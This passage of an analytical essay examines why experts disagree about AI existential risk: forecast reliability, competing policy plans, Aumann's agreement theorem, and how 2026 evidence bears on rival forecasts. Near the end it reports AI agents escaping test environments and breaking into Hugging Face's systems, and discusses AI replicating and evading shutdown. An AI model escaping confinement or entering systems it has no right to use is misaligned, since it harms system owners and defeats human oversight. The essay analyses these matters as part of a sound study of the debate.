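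Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge a limit to their own side's argument. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker needs only a model and a target, and doesn't have to wait for organizations such as hospitals to adopt AI, which may take years because they have to change how they work. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about jobs than about attacks. For attacks, they rely on a separate argument about strengthening defenses.

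### Should probabilities of extinction guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against basing policy on forecasts of existential risk from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from releasing a model because of a forecast therefore has to justify relying on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no available justification is good enough.

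Forecasters can't estimate the risk of human extinction by AI by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, because there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither the extinction of animals nor the Industrial Revolution can be used to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. Forecasters also have no theory of AI comparable to the one astronomers use for large asteroids. Astronomers can estimate that risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones.

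That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the organizers' graph.

A good track record can't settle which of them to trust, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because ordinary scoring hardly notices exaggerated fears of rare events. They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. The chance that the first has the better average logarithmic score reaches 95% only after about a hundred million forecasts:

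- Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the second forecaster loses about 0.01 or less on each, so the average loss per question is of the order of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- Luck changes individual scores far more than that. Its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes something like 1/0.0001², or a hundred million, to reveal the difference.

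This number depends partly on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is a large but not impossible tournament. Even then, nobody would know whether the skill carried over to predicting extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

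Defenders of these forecasts reply that policymakers can't avoid estimating the risk, because calling a danger "negligible" is also an estimate, only a less precise one. Numbers also let readers see when a forecaster has changed their mind. If a forecaster keeps misjudging AI's near-term progress, others have a reason to doubt their longer-term forecasts.

One weakness in the critics' case is that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes its own judgment about probabilities when it claims that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high. They had partly anticipated this objection by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to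 restrict freedom. That position is respectable, but it is a political principle, and skepticism about forecasts can't establish it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to use numbers without overstating what is known. Suppose a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and at most 4/6, which is called Plausibility, because all three unseen sides could have stars. A person who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects ignorance, which a single probability hides.

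An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 experiment could, in principle, have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
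| Certain of no catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Resulting probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 50.05% | 99.85% |

These figures are hypothetical, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that they did differ in Belief. But the example shows that two people can have very different probabilities because one is more confident that things will go well, even when the other has no better evidence of disaster. Organizers could check for this by also asking participants how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

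Lohn admits that the method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which rule the analyst uses. Lohn also grants that people would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

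His method would also leave open what a government should do. An official who acts only on positive evidence would look at Belief and wait, while one who wants to rule out disaster would look at Plausibility and act.

### Slow development or build resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay is the best recent case against drastic restrictions. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms before anyone has demonstrated them, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A policy with more of these features needs more justification.

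They think restrictions on access to AI would also fail. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet controlling it has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To enforce a ban on dangerous capabilities, a government would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and keep tightening the rules as technology improved. Even then, a single cheaper training method could defeat the effort.

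Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use it, but so could defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses with AI, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that would-be bioterrorists can't get the materials. They don't expect a painless transition, and they acknowledge that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work their plan requires.

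The AI Futures Project published the most detailed case for slowing down on July 9, 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the group offers it as a recommendation and not as a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and the United States and China delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo described five options that American presidential candidates debate in the scenario:

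| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead at full speed |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to proceed cautiously, with each side able to check on the other |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

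Plan A would work roughly as follows:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace the chips that already exist. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to data centers that both sides can inspect. Centers that train new models publish all their research. Centers that only answer customers' questions stay private, with slow internal connections that make them very inefficient for training.
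3. The two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches the best human minds, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment.
4. If the deal collapses, either side can destroy the new data centers with built-in switches. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

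The last step matters because the deal would let computing power accumulate. The group guesses that a hundred times as many chips would make AI research about ten times as fast, so a race that resumed after several years would be even more dangerous than today's.

Plan A has critics on both sides. Semafor reported that accelerationists dismissed its premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government alarmed enough to sign such a deal would probably just take over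 the AI companies. In August, Kokotajlo himself gave Plan A only an 18% chance of adoption, and Plan D 20%.

The two proposals partly address different dangers. Screening DNA orders would hinder a terrorist, but nobody has shown that it would stop a superintelligence. Plan A puts loss of control first on its list of problems and terrorism last. A government could adopt both proposals, and someone who fears both dangers should probably want it to.

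The two sides disagree about whether AI has a chokepoint. Narayanan and Kapoor say it has no equivalent of uranium, while Plan A treats chips as the equivalent. Alexander grants that chips won't remain a chokepoint, because better chips and methods will eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. Both sides therefore expect control to weaken with time. Narayanan and Kapoor think control would gain a few months, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would gain more than a decade. These estimates measure different things, since the first is based on how quickly others copy an existing model and the second on how long a country would need to build superintelligence with hidden chips. Engineers and intelligence agencies could study both questions without settling whether AI will want power.

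Narayanan and Kapoor's own test also counts only partly against Plan A. The plan is precautionary, but a treaty approved by a legislature would not bypass democracy, and a company that lost control of its own AI would be directly responsible for the harm, unlike a company whose customer misused a model.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a precise version of the intuition that honest people who share all their reasons should eventually agree. A prior is a person's probability for an event before she receives her evidence, and a posterior is her probability afterward. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end.

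A small example shows how powerful these conditions are. A ball is equally likely to be under any of nine cups, and Ana and Ben want to know whether it is under either cup 3 or cup 4. The ball is actually under cup 1, but Ana learns only that it is under cup 1, 2 or 3, and Ben learns only that it is under cup 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each knows which groups of cups the other can tell apart.

1. Ana says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2.
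2. Ben's answer tells Ana that he has narrowed the ball down to the first four cups. If Ana had known it was under cup 4, 5 or 6, she would now be certain that it was under cup 4.
3. Ana repeats 1/3. Ben concludes that the ball isn't under cup 4, and he changes his answer to 1/3.

Ana never mentions her evidence, but Ben learns enough from her unchanged estimate to agree with her.

The proof uses averages over the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If Ana's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number throughout that set, whatever she has privately learned. Her probability for the event given the whole set is an average of those posteriors, so it is that number too. The same is true of Ben. If they started with the same prior, they must give the event the same probability given the same set, so their posteriors are equal.

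Of the assumptions behind Aumann's agreement theorem, the common prior fails most clearly in the debate over AI. Skeptics start from a world that changes slowly, and the concerned camp starts from what usually happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction depend heavily on people's priors, because so little evidence bears on the question. The theorem doesn't imply that people with different priors will agree, however long they talk.

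The assumption that posteriors are common knowledge also fails, but less badly. Participants in the 2023 experiment came fairly close to meeting it because they could exchange their probabilities. In public debate, many people never give a probability, and Lohn's example shows that those who do may mean different things by it.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge that the two people share a prior and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Neither assumption holds here. Gus, the skeptic who saw no reason to follow alarmed alignment researchers, did not treat their estimates as soundly reasoned, so he could learn that they had changed their minds without changing his own. Ben, by contrast, changed his answer when Ana merely repeated hers.

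Unequal knowledge explains some disagreements in the wider field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because reading about the subject causes worry, or because worried people are more likely to read about it. But ignorance can't explain much of the disagreement in the 2023 experiment, where the skeptics studied the case for concern at length and hardly changed their views.

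### Is this a deep disagreement?

The philosopher Robert Fogelin was more pessimistic in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). Ordinary arguments work because the parties share many background beliefs and ways of settling disputes. Two people who disagree about the distance to a town can look at a map. In a deep disagreement, the parties lack this common background because their most basic commitments clash. Fogelin thought they could be careful, consistent and unbiased and still be unable to resolve their dispute by argument. One of his examples was abortion, where people may agree on every biological fact and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. They may still persuade each other, but not by giving reasons that both already accept.

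The dispute over long arguments and slow change comes closest to fitting this account. It concerns which evidence should count, so each side tends to defend its method with the kind of evidence the method favors. Skeptics cite past alarms that came to nothing, and the concerned camp argues from theory that this case is different. The principle that governments must justify restrictions to every reasonable person is also a basic commitment that better forecasts wouldn't refute.

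Much of the rest of the debate isn't a truly deep disagreement, where nobody could expect to be refuted by events that both sides would recognize. Both sides use probability, accept scored forecasts, and can often say what would change their minds. Alexander has described a future that would prove him wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis less likely. Thorstad and Tarsney examine instrumental convergence with the tools its defenders use.

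The two sides probably have enough common ground to agree on what would count as evidence later, but not on what to believe in the meantime. That is still a serious problem because governments have to choose a policy before the evidence arrives.

### Are hidden values the real cause?

Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk come mainly from causal claims and forecasts, which supports this diagnosis. Their method is worth examining because a reader might suspect that they missed moral conflict.

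The language models processed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

The models classified an optimistic and a pessimistic argument as conflicting if one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. By this test, 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk conflicted.

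Causal claims and forecasts made up 39.3% of the premises in these arguments but about two-thirds of the root disagreements, the ones that didn't depend on any other. Values made up 16.6% of the premises and a smaller share of the root disagreements. In the debate over AI companions, by contrast, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, so the method can detect a conflict over values when speakers express one.

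Koçak and colleagues respond to the suspicion about hidden values in two ways. Their models filled in unstated values, and the 2023 experiment, which gave opponents two months to state such values, led to the same conclusion.

The method could still miss some of them. A model that fills in a missing value on the assumption that the speaker is coherent will supply one that makes the argument work, such as "extinction is bad", which everyone shares. People may still differ on how much proof of danger justifies a restriction, or how much proof of safety justifies a release. When LeCun says that the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety, they may partly be applying different standards of proof, even though their stated disagreement looks causal.

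Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted the guests' arguments accurately, but it doesn't show that they correctly separated causal disagreements from moral ones. The study also compares opinions about risks, not about laws, so it can't show that values play an equally small part in the choice between Plan A and resilience.

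### Loyalty and money

Koçak and colleagues deliberately leave aside why people accept the premises they do. But participants in the debate have accused almost every camp of believing what its friends or funders want it to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the AI safety community is insular, and that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They suspect a similar bias among AI researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, and among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism.

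Other disagreements are about who funds each side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The attackers accused safety groups of running a paid influence campaign, and some said its aim was to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston collected over 10,000 posts on X and found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. He concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", but granted that safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scrutiny.

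Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his study can't show what share of all skepticism comes from people with a financial interest. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

The same suspicion can extend to the calmer participants, though having a stake in the debate doesn't show that anyone is insincere. Yudkowsky and Soares have already turned their argument into a book, and Narayanan and Kapoor are doing the same with their essay. The AI Futures Project has tied its reputation to its scenarios. Critics of present harms compete with the concerned camp for attention and grants.

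Explanations of this kind can account for why a group is slow to change its mind, but they can't show that its view is false. They also apply to so many people that they give an outsider little reason to prefer one camp. They are more useful for judging particular statements, because a claim deserves extra weight if the speaker could lose money or friends by making it. But this test is hard to apply. An AI company employee who calls for slower development seems to be risking her own income, but her critics can reply that a slowdown would protect her employer from competitors.

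## Whether new evidence narrows the gap

Accusations about motives would matter less if events could show who was right. By late 2026 both sides had a good deal of new evidence, including AI proofs of famous mathematical conjectures and break-ins by AI agents into real companies' systems. A group of experts who met at a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already doubted that such evidence would settle much. The workshop led to the joint essay in *Asterisk*.

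Toner and colleagues published the workshop's conclusions in January 2026. The workshop was about automated AI research, which turns useful assistants into superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion of AI capabilities was possible and that people should prepare for it now, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was.

### Four models of automated AI research

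AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues describe four ways this could continue.

In the *explosion* model, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. A productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but progress is so fast that they are soon automated too.

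The *fizzle* model begins the same way, but further advances become too hard to find and capabilities level off early. A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose each advance doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If every advance needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7 months. In theory, an endless series of such advances would take four years in total. If every advance instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

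The third model takes its name from *Amdahl's law*, a principle of computer science. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding and experiments and 20 days of deciding what to study. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, they take 8 days, and the whole project takes 28 days instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

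In the *expanding pie* model, researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If people also had to spend 20 days checking the 28-day project, it would take 48 days, which is only about twice as fast as before. Research might still advance very rapidly under this model, but people would remain central to it.

Early data can hardly distinguish these models. When AI has automated half the work, research can go at most twice as fast, whether the other half will be automated next year or never. The large gains come at the end, when research can go up to 20 times as fast with 95% of the work automated and up to 100 times as fast with 99%.

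### How each side explains contrary data

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to use evidence to decide between the two camps in advance, because each camp's assumptions let it explain any setback for its view as temporary.

In 2025, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software tools and would soon catch up.

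People who expect fast progress point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Their opponents can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

Both replies are reasonable, and events can sometimes test them. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in the period that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers. The weakness with the mouse and keyboard was therefore at least partly temporary, as the fast camp had expected. But the slow camp can offer another explanation, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real office work.

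Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could automate AI research would be good at much else. Toner and colleagues trace this to the questions of how much data an AI needs to learn a new task and how far a field depends on experiments that people must run one after another because each result shapes the next. Pinker's drug that still needs a clinical trial is an example of such dependence. If AI needs a lot of data and many slow experiments, large effects outside the companies will lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond.

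### What both sides wanted to measure

The participants still agreed that better measurements would be valuable. They proposed three kinds:

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Completing tasks that take people months; handling "messy" tasks; learning new skills on the job | May give early warning | Hard to define, and only indirectly about AI research |
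| Benchmarks for AI research | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Repeatable and easy to compare | Unlike real working conditions |
| Signs inside companies | Size of the tasks staff delegate to AI; the gap between internal and public models; researchers' impressions | Shows actual use | May arrive late, and companies may keep it secret |

A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of background, involves other people, or has no clear measure of success. Toner and colleagues rated progress on such tasks among the most valuable things to track, but few tests included them because clean tasks take less work to write and grade.

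A worse gap in the benchmarks for AI research is that Toner and colleagues knew of none for proposing ideas or setting strategy, the two most advanced kinds of work. Evidence about whether AI can do either might not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggested watching how quickly AI masters engineering and then experiments.

AI companies hold much of the best evidence and choose when to release it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to borrowing snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic also acknowledges that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control. This testimony is useful, but Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively, for example to attract investors.

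### Forecasts and outcomes

Past forecasts offer another test of whether new evidence narrows the gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The institute also puts the questions to superforecasters and the public.

One LEAP question was when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said the question hadn't felt harder to answer than others, but that only the accuracy of people's forecasts would show whether it was.

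An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Two groups of specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this miss alone doesn't prove that the experts were poor forecasters. But Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that other forecasts had erred in the same direction. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

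He compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, who was more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
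| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Economic growth and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* did well, since events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. In the scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

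Todd isn't neutral, because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he was hard on his own forecasts. A more serious limit is that the misses share a cause, which makes them closer to one mistake than to several. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Epoch AI found that one survey's median forecasts of AI progress for 2025 were mostly close, so not everyone underestimated progress badly. For example, respondents expected AI to score 40% on the math benchmark FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. Their one large miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

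These results weaken one argument for the skeptical camp. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 experiment were superforecasters, and their records seemed a reason to trust them over the concerned participants. But superforecasters as a group have now predicted the speed of AI progress less accurately than AI experts have. That should make people less confident in superforecasters' long timelines, but it doesn't show that a 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right, because both groups in 2023 expected powerful AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would follow.

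The concerned camp has its own failed forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he explained that cheaper scans had led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who read scans all day and never talked to anyone. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, uses the mistake to argue against regulating AI. The mistake better supports a narrower point, that an AI may master a task long before it replaces the people who do the job. It is weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

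### A forecast that both sides made

The joint essay in Asterisk predicted that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". The mathematical results of 2026 tested that forecast more than two years before that date, sooner than its authors expected.

Whether the forecast has already failed depends on two of its words, one of which is "independently". Its defenders could say that AI did not make these discoveries independently. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search toward certain avenues, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. But Alpöge acknowledges that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, and he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. His role resembles that of a supervisor who suggests promising directions to a doctoral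 student, and supervisors don't usually get the credit for the thesis.

The Riemann proof was also one of many. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, by Hindustan Times' count. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof combined many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, and that one of them called the implications "staggering".

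The other defense is that mathematics isn't science in the relevant sense. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for such checks. People who expect slow progress could therefore have predicted early success in mathematics, although the joint essay made no exception for it. On balance, the forecast has failed in mathematics and remains open for fields that depend on experiments.

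Small differences in wording can decide such questions. LEAP asked its experts about AI that would "substantially assist", and AI has clearly done that. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The strict terms make that date more defensible than it looks, but a dispute about the word "independently" could keep the question open after most mathematicians accept the result.

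The episode shows that opponents can agree on a forecast and both be wrong. When rival groups accept the same forecast, we can be fairly sure that neither did so only because it suited its theory, but both may have made the same mistake because they had seen the same evidence. In late 2025 both groups had watched the same models make the same blunders, and the *AI 2027* team had just moved its dates for strong AGI later. LEAP's experts and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 also expected mathematical breakthroughs to take longer. An agreed forecast may also get less scrutiny than a disputed one, because neither side has a reason to attack it.

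The failure doesn't refute either theory. It fits *AI 2027* better, since that scenario depends on AI becoming good at research soon, but it doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

### The best crux of 2023 and the incidents of 2026

The strongest convergent crux in the 2023 experiment was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by the end of 2030, that AI systems could survive and spread without human help. In 2026, AI agents escaped closed test environments, reached the internet and entered real companies' systems. METR investigated one of these incidents, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Shapira lists METR's investigation among the sources for his October discussion with Robert Wright.

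The incidents resemble the crux, but they don't meet its terms:

| What the question requires | How the incidents compare |
|---|---|
| A conclusion by METR or a similar evaluator about leading models | METR examined the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in one incident, which is a narrower task |
| Replication | Leaving a test environment isn't the same as setting up a working copy elsewhere |
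| Acquiring resources | The agents reached systems they had no right to use, but they were looking for help with a test, not for a way to support themselves |
| Evading deactivation | Escaping confinement doesn't show that an AI could survive a determined attempt to switch it off |

The question therefore remains open, though a finding by 2030 looks more likely than it did in 2023. Judging by the participants' own figures, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to about 0.27% if they now gave such a finding a 20% chance, up from 1% in 2023. That is nearly three times as high, but still far below the concerned camp's estimates.

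For Blake and Yael, the pair with the median result, the new evidence would widen the gap. If both now saw a 50% chance that evaluators would find something by 2030, Yael's estimate would rise from 22.9% to about 25%, while Blake's would stay near 0.2%. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing by then, which the incidents make less likely.

Better AI won't change the mind of a skeptic who accepts the facts but sees no path from capable machines to extinction. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is one such skeptic. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk described the Hugging Face incident to him and asked why it didn't worry him more. Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, but he considers extinction by AI about as likely as an alien landing and blames science fiction for the fear. He thinks biological and nuclear war are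 the real existential risks.

### Who changed their mind

Some people did change their views. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had become more worried by September 2026, but the change began before that autumn's alarm. He had already written in *Delegation and Destruction* that he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers" as he learned more about what the future of AI might look like. Pinker conceded that he had underestimated language models but did not accept that they might cause extinction.

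Politicians and executives seem to have moved further than most of the debaters. By October, President Trump had hosted the heads of AI companies, who signed a joint commitment on their responsibilities. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a second $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group. Wright mostly credited the agents that broke out. But a politician who fears voters may act differently without believing anything new about AI. Wright told Shapira that Trump was mainly "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train", and guessed that the investigation would come to nothing after the election.

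Others accepted part of their opponents' case. In early 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quoted the writer Casey Mock's judgment that the doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". By November that judgment was harder to defend. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right. He thinks this makes the missing economic growth and job losses more puzzling, and he counts their absence as evidence for the normal-technology view.

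Hanania's point is a good argument against people who predicted mass unemployment by now, but a much weaker one against *AI 2027*, which also predicted a fairly ordinary economy in 2026.

Narayanan has not changed his view, and he has explained why more clearly than anyone else in his camp. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that his framework is correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He takes self-improvement seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and people and AI to achieve a "co-superintelligence" together.

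His main evidence is software engineering, where people have adopted AI fastest. He told Mounk in their interview that AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed engineers is still growing. He divides the work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for it if it fails. AI has shortened the second part, but by Amdahl's law, even eliminating it would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan adds that the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved, which is the expanding pie model in practice.

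Mounk objected that AI might learn to do those parts too, and that new companies built around AI could need far less human judgment than today's organizations do. Narayanan's evidence can't rule this out, since it covers only the first few years. It does refute the simple prediction that programmers would become obsolete once AI could write the code.

The keynote came before the proofs and most of the public alarm of that autumn, but its argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. The phrase "unless and until" also makes the framework hard to test, because Narayanan excludes the event that *AI 2027* predicts, and nothing that happens before that event can show him to be wrong. *AI 2027* has the same weakness, because until AI fully automates research, the acceleration it predicts could still be to come.

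### Tests on long, messy tasks

In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who organized the CSET workshop, joined the project, but nobody who wrote *AI 2027* did.

Both camps have reason to accept this kind of test. Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* co-wrote the workshop report that ranked messy tasks among the most valuable things to measure, and Narayanan has long complained that ordinary benchmarks leave them out. But Larsen's group can agree that messy tasks matter without accepting any particular CRUX result, and it had no part in choosing the tasks.

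In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published what they called early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence is directly relevant to the dispute but does little to settle it. Even *AI 2027* didn't forecast that AI would surpass people at research by the summer of 2026, so only a success would have surprised either camp.

The same studies would be more informative if the organizers repeated them every year and both groups wrote down their predictions in advance, as Kahneman's protocol for adversarial collaboration requires. An early success would count against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect such research to need people for a long time, while Kokotajlo had given 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, so repeated failures into the 2030s would count against his.
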